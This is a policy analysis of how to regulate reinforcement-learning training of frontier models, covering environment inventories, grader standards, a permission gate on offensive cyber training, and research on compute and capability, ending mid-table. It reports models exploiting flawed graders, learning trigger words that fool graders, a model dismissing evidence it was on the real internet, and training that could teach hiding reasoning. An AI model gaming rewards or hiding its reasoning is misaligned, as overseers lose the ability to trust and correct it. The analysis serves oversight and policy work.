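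The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour when a developer trains a model on nothing else. It doesn't show how much harm 80 of them would do among thousands of sound ones. The experiment is also a strong argument against capping the number of environments, because a cap of 100 would have allowed this training run.

The link to the real incidents is weaker. In a later assessment of four of them, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning that led Claude Mythos 5 to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet. The behaviour appeared in some RL rollouts but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. A misconfigured test environment had also left the models connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened otherwise. Adding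 more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, so capping the number of environments could also lead developers to drop some that improve safety.

### A cap, a minimum standard or an inventory

The main objection to limiting verifiers is that a cap on their quality would penalise accurate grading. In the example of the task with a 2% success rate, suppose a developer has a grader that passes 0.1% of wrong attempts, and a rule forces it to use one that passes 5%. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong rises from 5% to 71%. Training would become less productive, which is the purpose of the rule, but the model would also learn to cheat far more. If flawed environments are as harmful as Anthropic believes, this is a bad way to slow progress.

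A cap on the range of gradable work avoids the worst of this, because it could forbid RL on new kinds of work while letting developers grade the permitted kinds as accurately as they can. It would still discourage research on judge models, which are also useful for monitoring AI systems and catching cheating.

A minimum standard, the opposite of a quality cap, would forbid training with graders that make too many mistakes. Anthropic imposed something similar on itself. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It introduced a common specification, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again before use.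 During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

A law setting such a standard would need a maximum error rate and a way to test it. If a grader rejects n wrong attempts in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that it passes fewer than about 3/n of similar attempts. Showing that the rate is below 0.23% therefore takes about 1,300 attempts known to be wrong, or 3.9 million for 3,000 environments with one grader each. Automated checks could do much of this testing, but a model in training may later find a trick that none of the test attempts used. Monitoring would therefore have to continue throughout the run, and people would have to act on its warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

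A minimum standard would slow a developer only while checking lagged behind production. After that, it could speed up progress, because less compute would go to rewarding wrong attempts. It is therefore a better tool for preventing misbehaviour than for limiting capability. Developers already want accurate graders for commercial reasons, so a standard would matter most for flaws they may tolerate because their product's test scores don't suffer.

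Requiring developers to keep an inventory of environments would be easier to introduce than either a cap or a standard. For each environment, the developer would record its tasks, tools, type of grader, known flaws and number of rollouts. Regulators could calculate several units from the same records, so they would not need to choose one in advance. They could then see which unit best predicts capability, which nobody outside the companies can currently test. The inventory should also cover environments that developers use to generate examples for ordinary training, since Barber and Denain found that developers often use successful rollouts this way.

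Large developers probably have much of this information already. Anthropic could identify 80 environments with a record of cheating or a known loophole, and it searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL, for signs of further incidents. Publishing an inventory would reveal a company's training priorities, so regulators would have to keep it confidential. The inventory would show which domains a developer trains in and how heavily, which an inspector would need to know to enforce a restriction on any domain, though it would not slow any developer down by itself.

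## The case for restricting training by domain: offensive cyber tasks

The harms people fear most from AI are specific, such as attacks on computer systems or help with making biological weapons. Most RL has little to do with either, but a limit on operations, loss or the number of environments slows all of it. A domain gate would restrict only listed kinds of dangerous tasks, by requiring developers to get permission before training a model on them. Offensive cyber tasks, in which a model practises breaking into systems, are a good example because AI companies already have to decide whether to train on them.

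A gate can also cover training runs too small to exceed a limit on operations. Suppose a developer has 500 hacking tasks and trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 320 rollouts of each, at 100,000 tokens per rollout, for a total of 16 billion tokens. Generating the rollouts and updating the model once on each takes about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, about one eight-hundredth of the European threshold and an eighth of the post-training cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

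Cyber tasks also suit RL because a program can often check whether an attack worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real security flaws. To prove that an attack worked, the model must retrieve a secret from outside the area it has permission to use. A judge model then checks that the model used the intended flaw, because models sometimes get in through a different one. A developer could turn tests like this into training environments fairly easily, so a shortage of verifiers would probably not hold back cyber training for long.

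### How the gate would work

A gate on offensive cyber training could have five steps.

1. A regulator publishes a definition of the gated tasks, with examples. The definition depends on what the verifier rewards, because an inspector can read a grader's code but not a developer's intentions.
2. The developer labels each environment in its inventory as free, gated or unclear, and asks for a ruling on the unclear ones.
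3. Before training on any gated environment, the developer applies for permission. The application names the starting model, the environments, the planned number of rollouts and the purpose. The regulator can refuse, allow the training only for a separate restricted model, or allow it for a general model with safeguards.
4. The permission sets conditions on who may use the model, including the developer's own staff, and on how the developer protects its parameters from theft.
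5. After training, independent testers measure the model's cyber skill with the safeguards switched off. They also test models that had no gated training, since cyber skill may arise from other training.

The gate should apply only to training, because developers need to run hacking tests to learn what their models can do. But a developer could save the successful rollouts from those tests and use them as ordinary training examples. It could also train a general model on the outputs of a restricted one. The definition of gated training would have to cover both.

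The choice of test in the last step can change the verdict. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 was well behind Claude Mythos 5, the company's restricted model, at turning flaws into working attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. That version completed a full attack on one simulated company in 8 of 10 attempts. The networks had common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused credentials, and nobody was defending them. Writing a new exploit and working through a badly protected network are different skills, so the testers would need to measure both.

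### Which tasks to gate

The same files can support very different tasks. For a software project with a known security flaw, one grader could reward a repair that removes the flaw without breaking the program, another could reward any input that crashes the program, and a third could reward taking control of it. If the rule defines offensive tasks by what they reward, the repair task is unrestricted and the takeover task needs permission, but the crash task is harder to classify. The table applies the same approach to other tasks.

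| Training task | What the verifier rewards | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported bug | The program's tests pass | Free |
| Spot a break-in from a company's activity records | The right event and machine | Free |
| Find a flaw in source code | A real flaw in the right place | Unclear |
| Find a flaw in a program without its source code | A real flaw in the right place | Unclear, closer to gated |
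| Turn a known flaw into a working attack | Control of the program | Gated |
| Break into a simulated company network | Reaching a chosen file or machine | Gated |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Retrieving a hidden piece of text | Depends on the exercise |

Finding flaws is the hardest case, because the work is the same whether the finder will patch them or exploit them. One possible line is in Anthropic's rules for using Opus 5. Any user can ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but the company's filters block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that people run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. But the line works poorly for open-source software, because attackers can read that source code too.

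A regulator could instead separate finding flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which covers 228 open-source projects, grades attempts on a scale from 0.2 for causing a certain kind of crash to 1.0 for taking over a program's execution. Anthropic treats scores above 0.4 as signs of more serious risk. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 reached the top score on only 4 targets, against 13 for Mythos 5. Testers can therefore measure the two skills separately. A regulator could leave rewards for causing crashes unrestricted and require permission for rewards further up the scale.

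Capture-the-flag exercises, which security courses and competitions use, range from short puzzles to complete break-ins. Restricting training on all of them would now cover some skills that publicly available models already have. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this restricted model solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic tried from the Cybench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, also solved them all. It would make more sense to label each exercise by the most dangerous action it rewards.

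Export controls have faced a similar problem of definition. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, agreed to control technology for developing intrusion software. Security researchers objected that this covered their own exchanges about flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Exemptions by purpose suit training less well than exports. Each export has a recipient and a stated use, but a model that learns to write exploits for a defensive project can also write them for anyone else who gets access.

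### Three ways to restrict a skill

A developer can leave cyber tasks out of training, train a separate model for approved users, or train a general model fully and add safeguards at release, and each option carries different risks.

| Approach | Who can use the skill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave cyber tasks out of training | Nobody, except for skill that arises from other training | Defenders lose the skill too |
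| Train a separate restricted model | Approved users | An approved user may misuse the model, or a thief may steal it |
| Train fully and add safeguards at release | Approved users, and anyone who gets past the safeguards | Filters miss some attacks and block some legitimate work |

Anthropic has tried versions of all of these except training a separate cyber model. In April 2026 it limited access to Mythos Preview to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. A week later it released the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, and reported that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to hold down cyber skill while improving other skills. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering.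 This is consistent with a successful effort, but one comparison between two models isn't enough to establish how much the effort contributed.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally left cyber tasks out of training altogether for its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks as it became more capable in general. A leading developer can therefore leave cyber tasks out of training and still sell a competitive coding model, whatever the effect on cyber skill.

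Anthropic took another approach with its strongest models, releasing each in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, while a small number of trusted partners can use Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026). Because both forms are the same model, restricting access to Mythos does not keep offensive cyber skill out of the public product's parameters. A thief who copied those parameters could run the model without Anthropic's filters.

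A developer can change the filters much faster than it can retrain the model. For Opus 5, a small program called a probe examines the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Fortune (2026) reports that some users found Fable 5's safeguards too strict for coding and security work. Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often. A developer that left the skill out of training and later decided this was too cautious would have to train the model again.

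OpenAI has focused more on deciding who gets access. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Around the same time, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it rated as having high cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, according to the security company Penligent. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant for defensive work that refuses fewer requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

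Individuals can join the programme by proving their identity, and companies can apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved uses include security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a smaller group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It kept the same structure for GPT-5.5, reducing refusals for approved defenders while still limiting requests that could cause real harm. These rules resemble the conditions in the gate's fourth step. However, a variant can refuse less without being more skilled, and a gate on training would not apply to a developer that only made an existing model more permissive.

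In all these cases the company made its own decision. OpenAI's framework rates what a model can do, regardless of the tasks it was trained on. The evaluations for Opus 5 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, AI research and misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic reports cyber results separately. Mowshowitz had remarked in April that cyber was still missing from the policy's list of risks, despite Mythos.

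California's SB 53 and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI both list cyberattacks among the risks for developers to assess, but neither requires permission before training on cyber tasks. The closest proposal to a domain limit is a recommendation to give California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which would restrict AI research rather than hacking.

### The PHP flaws and the defenders' objection

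Security researchers object that a gate would delay protection as well as attacks. Their best recent example is PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on almost any PHP server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. Before the fixes were ready, European and British cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline.

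The security company Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team found both flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with maintainers, researchers and security companies to prepare protections before the flaws became public.

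Exploit writing was an important part of that defence. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the maintainers already knew of the problem. Calif then used AI to help build working exploits, and the maintainers prepared fixes. A rule that allowed training on bug-finding but restricted training on exploit-writing would therefore have restricted the skill that showed the bugs were dangerous.

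Delay could also have been harmful. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the fixes. Wiz's discovery suggests that other skilled teams, including criminal ones, could have found the flaws within weeks using similar models. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful exploitation but no mass attacks at that point. If a gate had delayed the audit by several months while attackers used models from developers it didn't cover, the outcome could have been much worse.

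The case shows that a skill useful to Calif was also available to ordinary customers, within whatever limits OpenAI's safeguards imposed. It doesn't show that defenders need models with special cyber training, because Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. It also doesn't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill came from training on cyber tasks, so we can't tell from it whether a gate would have prevented the discovery.

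Supporters of a gate can reply that it should restrict access to the trained model and only rarely forbid the training. Calif was working on an audit funded by OpenAI, and Wiz belongs to Google, so both could easily have qualified as vetted users. Under such a gate, a developer could still train a model to write exploits, give it to such teams first and keep it from the general public. The regulator would also need a deadline for its decisions, since a six-month wait for permission would delay defenders even if permission were always granted.

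Vetting is harder for the small projects that maintain much of the internet's software. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a new security team that relied on volunteers and a grant, and had to arrange both model access and funding to scan code. Constantin reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders with few resources, which should help with the cost. A public access scheme could also approve a project's maintainers as a group, so that each volunteer would not have to persuade every AI company.

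Restricting customers also does not prevent attacks that start inside the developer. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A model approved for gated training would need isolated test systems and close monitoring from the first training run, before any vetted defender receives it.

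## Does the same computation buy the same capability?

A limit on operations works only if computation is a good guide to what a model can do. Critics doubt this, because two developers using the same amount of computation can choose different methods, tasks, graders and starting models. Experiments so far show that computation predicts the outcome of an RL run well once a developer has fixed everything else. But when experiments hold computation roughly fixed and change only the starting model, the tasks or the graders, the results can differ widely.

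### What raised the ceiling in the founding study

Khatri and colleagues, who introduced the compute-performance curve in October 2025, used most of their 400,000 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem.

They began with a method similar to GRPO and changed one part at a time, in runs of roughly 4,000 GPU-hours. Several changes raised the ceiling, including an increase in numerical precision. In RL, one program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small errors in them distort the update. Using 32-bit numbers for the model's last layer in both programs raised the fitted ceiling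 from 0.52 to 0.61.

Three changes also raised the ceiling: dropping tasks that the model already passed at least 90% of the time, leaving groups with identical rewards out of the update, and replacing DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, with newer update rules. Within DAPO, the ceiling also depended on the setting that limits how far a single update can raise a token's probability. None of these changes needs much extra computation.

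The table gives fitted values for some of the later runs, which combined the best choices into one recipe.

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger starting model | 4,242 | 0.710 |

The larger model was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It beat the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout took more compute to pretrain, so a measure of total training compute would reflect part of its advantage, but a measure of RL compute alone would not.

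According to the fitted curves, a run with the longer rollout limit improves more slowly but ends up performing better. After 4,000 GPU-hours it has made only 12% of its eventual gain, compared with about 70% for a run with the shorter limit. A cap of 4,000 GPU-hours would therefore favour methods that learn quickly and level off early.

To see how much of this could be chance, Khatri and colleagues repeated the standard recipe three times. The ceilings varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The gain from higher precision is more than four times that margin. However, the margin comes from the final recipe, which is stable. The early tests used methods that often broke down in longer runs, so their results may vary more.

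### When computation does predict the result

The best evidence for limiting operations comes from the same study. Starting from the full recipe, Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all versions reached ceilings within the 0.02 margin. Even the change in precision, which had added 0.09 in the early tests, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The choices mainly affected speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered the curve's steepness from 2.01 to 1.77.

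This is likely because several of the improvements fix the same instability, so a recipe with most of them can still work when one is missing. If the leading developers all have good recipes now, their differences in method may matter less than the early tests suggest. But the precision improvement helped again when the team trained Scout, so an improvement that is redundant for one model can still matter for another.

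The full recipe's results were also predictable. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of these runs matched the next 8,000. For the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half put the ceiling at 0.645, and the estimate stayed the same when the team left out more of the early data. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, fitted to the same half implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. The original method's results could not be forecast this way because training became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts reached the length limit.

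Most of these forecasts extended only to twice the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds extrapolation reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A legislature that sets a cap for several years would need forecasts over a much wider range. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds that nobody can estimate a ceiling reliably until a run is long enough for the score to level off. Before that, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount to the score, and a curve with no ceiling fits the data as well as a curve with one.

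Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so their study is more direct evidence about limits on chip time than about limits on FLOPs. One of their improvements kept the chips that generate rollouts working while other chips updated the model. This saved GPU-hours partly by cutting idle time. Idle chips perform no operations, so that part of the saving would not appear in a count of FLOPs.

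The study also did little to vary the tasks and did not compare graders of different accuracy. A review, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), lists data and grader quality among the inputs that can move the ceiling, and precision, the update rule and the order of tasks among those that mainly change the speed. This division fits the tests of the full recipe better than the early tests. If it is right, developers who use the same good method and the same amount of computation can still get very different results when their training tasks differ in quality.

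### More environments and more varied ones

The clearest test of how the number of environments affects capability is by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 small environments, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They trained each of four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the environments, with otherwise identical set-ups. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none had trained on. All four models did better with more environments. The amount of data does not explain the improvement, since each environment can generate an unlimited number of problems.

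They also took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training it for another 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 new environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Training it for another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old problems instead raised the score by 0.49 points. The new environments therefore gave about 22 times as much improvement per GPU-hour. The difference is extreme because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, so the gain did not come only from their number.

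Training on more environments doesn't always help, though. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on 50 environments raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 49.2 to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it only to 50.4. Combining the original 50 into tasks with several parts raised it to 50.8. Such small differences could be partly chance, but a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 50.2 with 50 combined environments and 48.8 with 300 separate ones. A developer under a cap on the number of environments could therefore combine the ones it already had.

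The gains also shrink as a collection grows. *DeliveryGym* (2026) trains a model to plan deliveries in simulated cities and scores it by the income it earns. With the number of rollouts fixed at 2,400, using eight city maps instead of one raised income by 61%, but the step from four maps to eight added only 14%. Within one city, increasing the pool of possible tasks from 200 to 144,000 raised income by 47%, but the last step, a 45-fold increase from 3,200 tasks, raised it by only 11%. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a model to operate a computer and found a modest gain from using 80 environments instead of 10 with the same number of rollouts. The model learned by copying a teacher model's rollouts, because repeating the comparison with RL would have cost too much.

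Whether varied training problems appear to help can depend on the test. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 generated coding problems. In one run, every problem asked the model to write a program. In the other, the problems came equally from four environments, which also included predicting a program's output and finding inputs that break it. The model from the mixed run was slightly worse at solving new coding problems on the first attempt but better when given ten attempts. The number of problems mattered less. The model's progress levelled off early with 25,000 real coding problems and also with 81,000.

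### Task difficulty and old rollouts

A task that the model always passes or always fails contributes nothing to a GRPO update, so task difficulty should matter a great deal on a fixed budget. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists. With a fixed set of short lists, the share of tasks with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With a fixed range that included very long lists, learning continued, but most tasks were unsuitable, so the computation used on them achieved little. Lengthening the lists as the model improved kept most tasks useful and gave the best results on other environments.

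Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on sets of 3,036 coding problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard. Easy problems gave the fastest early progress, but medium ones did as well or better overall and helped more on harder tests. The model learned slowly from hard problems because it rarely earned a reward. The comparisons used the same number of training steps, but the operations per step can differ with the length of the rollouts, so computation was only roughly equal.

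A developer can also make hard tasks useful with rollouts from earlier work. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, selected 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all of 512 attempts. Their method has three steps:

1. The model keeps attempting each problem until it finds one correct solution.
2. The developer cuts that solution off at three points, 40 to 80% of the way through, and adds each opening to the problem. This creates three easier versions.
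3. The model trains by RL on the easier versions together with the original problem. It earns rewards for finishing the solution, but no update tries to make it copy the opening.

Success on the easier versions carried over to the originals. The best alternative trained the model to imitate the solutions before RL. The new method reached the same score on the training problems with half the FLOPs, including those spent on the initial search. With equal FLOPs, its final score was more than three times the alternative's, a difference of over 45 percentage points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition not used in training, the advantage was 12 points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 30 points on the training problems.

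This is unusually direct evidence about operations, because Setlur and colleagues matched FLOPs instead of GPU-hours or steps. The factor of two is probably too high for ordinary training, since they chose problems on which ordinary RL wastes most of its computation. But they also counted the operations their method used to find the solutions. A developer that had stored solutions from earlier runs could skip the search, and a count of the new run would leave out the operations that produced them. Solutions from a different model worked about as well, so the stored rollouts need not be the developer's own.

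Developers can also improve a model by combining versions saved during a finished RL run. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) does this for a DeepSeek model, raising its average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 53.26% to 55.35%. The gain is small, but it requires no additional RL steps, so a limit on steps would not prevent it.

### Grader accuracy

Some grading errors do little damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems, using about 64 GPU-hours per run. They deliberately corrupted the test results during training, then measured the models with correct tests. In the main experiment, they swapped passes and failures for every rollout in some groups. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost less than one percentage point when 20% of groups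 were reversed and about two points at 30%, but its performance dropped sharply at 40%.

The mathematics of GRPO explains why. Reversing a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage and leaves its size the same. If this happens with probability p, then

expected advantage = (1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the correct advantage. With p = 0.2, the average update still points in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength. With p = 0.5 it contains no information.

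Errors did more harm when they affected single rollouts than when they affected whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single-rollout errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 with correct grading. The number of errors therefore isn't enough to predict the result. The figures are imprecise, though. The test had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

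Real graders make errors that follow a pattern. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge model, the model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, while the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 0.704. The untrained model scored 0.487, so training with the smaller judge gave about half the improvement of correct grading. Each judge was tested in one run, and the judges use different amounts of computation, so total computation was not exactly equal. Even so, the gap is much larger than any difference between the random errors at 10%.

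Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and found that the main question is whether the model can learn to trigger an error. For random errors, they describe a simple measure of how much information the grader gives:

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts that pass) − (share of right attempts that fail)

If a grader passes 30% of wrong attempts and fails 10% of right ones, J is 0.6, and the model learns at about 60% of the normal speed. It learns nothing at J = 0 and gets worse when J is negative. Slower learning doesn't necessarily lower the final score if the developer can train for longer. Under a cap on operations, the developer can't train for longer, so an accurate grader would matter more.

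A grader's average error rate is a poor guide to its effect on training when the model can learn to trigger the errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on simple generated problems, in which a faulty grader passed any answer containing the word "python". The trained model answered correctly 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound grader. When the grader instead passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The errors that matter most may therefore be rare at the start of training.

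A more accurate grader can also improve the trained model less than expected. One mathematics grader in the review was far more accurate than the standard program at classifying answers, but using it for rewards raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

### The models that improved with random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that training with a grader that assigns rewards at random can still raise a model's scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards in that study raised the MATH-500 benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition.

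Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains came from the rule that limits the size of each update. They argued that the rule favours behaviour the model is already likely to produce, which for this Qwen model includes a style of reasoning in code that works well on mathematics. The later *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too weak to explain the gains. It suggests instead that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so rewarding answers by coin toss reinforces fewer wrong ones.

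Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also found that the standard chat format made the Qwen model perform much worse before RL, and much of the apparent gain from RL came from getting used to that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in the gains on MATH-500. On another test, LiveMathBench, it found only a marginal improvement, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

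Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. It used versions of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. One was saved at the end of the main stage of pretraining, and another after 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. Both trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With rollouts from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version 13.7. With rollouts from the earlier version, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points respectively.

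Some single runs did far better, and one raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80%. But finding the best of 16 runs requires a test with correct answers, which the rewards did not supply, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards achieve. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A version that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt still told it to solve a mathematics problem, but never rose above 23% without that instruction. The training seems to have made the model use skills it already had.

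Their most important result for a limit on operations came from RL with correct rewards. Two saved versions of OLMo 2, which had the same number of parameters and differed only in their pretraining, both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems before RL. After the same RL, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Neither a count of RL operations nor a test of arithmetic skill before RL would have predicted the gap.

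Pretraining loss might have been a better predictor. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation got stronger as RL compute increased. This supports Pachocki's view that RL mostly draws on what a model learned in pretraining. The result is compatible with the large gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal loss but did not receive the same RL.

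### How far the results apply to frontier models

Almost all of these experiments used small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grading errors in long tasks where the model uses tools, which are now a central use of RL.

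Even the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, at 100,000 GPU-hours, was small by the standards of current law. Its chips have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOPs per second. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for RL, the run used between 4.5 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, less than 1/500 of California's threshold. Leading developers publish few comparisons of this kind, so the last column of the table is a judgement of how well each result would apply to their models.

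| Input changed | Measured effect | Trust at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| Method, in early tests | Higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 (Khatri and colleagues) | Low, because the gain nearly vanished in the full recipe for the same model |
| Method, within a full recipe | Most ceilings stayed within 0.02 (Khatri and colleagues) | Moderate, because the runs were long but mostly on mathematics |
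| Starting model | Better result with a sixth of the RL compute (Khatri and colleagues); 55% against 8.5% from equal starting scores (Mao and colleagues) | High for the direction, low for the size |
| Number and variety of environments | 3.37 points from new environments against 0.49 from old problems (Zeng and colleagues); 0.2 points from six times as many (*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*) | Moderate for the direction; the size depends on what the model has already learned |
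| Task difficulty | Learning stops when all tasks become easy (Zeng and colleagues) | High, because it follows from how GRPO calculates advantages |
| Reuse of old rollouts | Same training score with half the FLOPs (Setlur and colleagues) | Low for the size, because the problems were unusually hard for the model |
| Random grading errors | Less than one point lost with 20% of groups reversed (Plesner and colleagues) | Low, because the tasks were short and the intervals wide |
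| Errors a model can trigger | Accuracy of 0.6% instead of 85.6% (Gupta and Joshi) | High for the direction, since Anthropic has seen its own models exploit graders; low for the size |
| Random rewards | 21.4 points for one Qwen model, little for Llama (Gupta and Joshi) | Low, because memorised test questions probably explain much of the gain |

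## Do skills stay within the domain that was trained?

Most of the experiments on computation tested models on the kinds of task they had trained on. A domain gate raises a different question, because it assumes that a model which never practises breaking into systems will stay poor at it. If ordinary coding practice teaches much of the same skill, the gate removes only part of the gain. The gain has two parts:

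gain in the gated domain = direct gain + transferred gain

The direct gain is the part of a model's improvement that disappears if a developer leaves out the gated training and keeps everything else. The transferred gain is the rest of the improvement. In a comparison of two generations of a model, the transferred gain also includes the effect of better pretraining, which a gate on RL doesn't limit.

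With invented scores on a hacking test, the same total gain can lead to opposite verdicts on a gate.

| Source of the skill | Score before training | After permitted training only | After permitted and gated training | Share of the gain a gate removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
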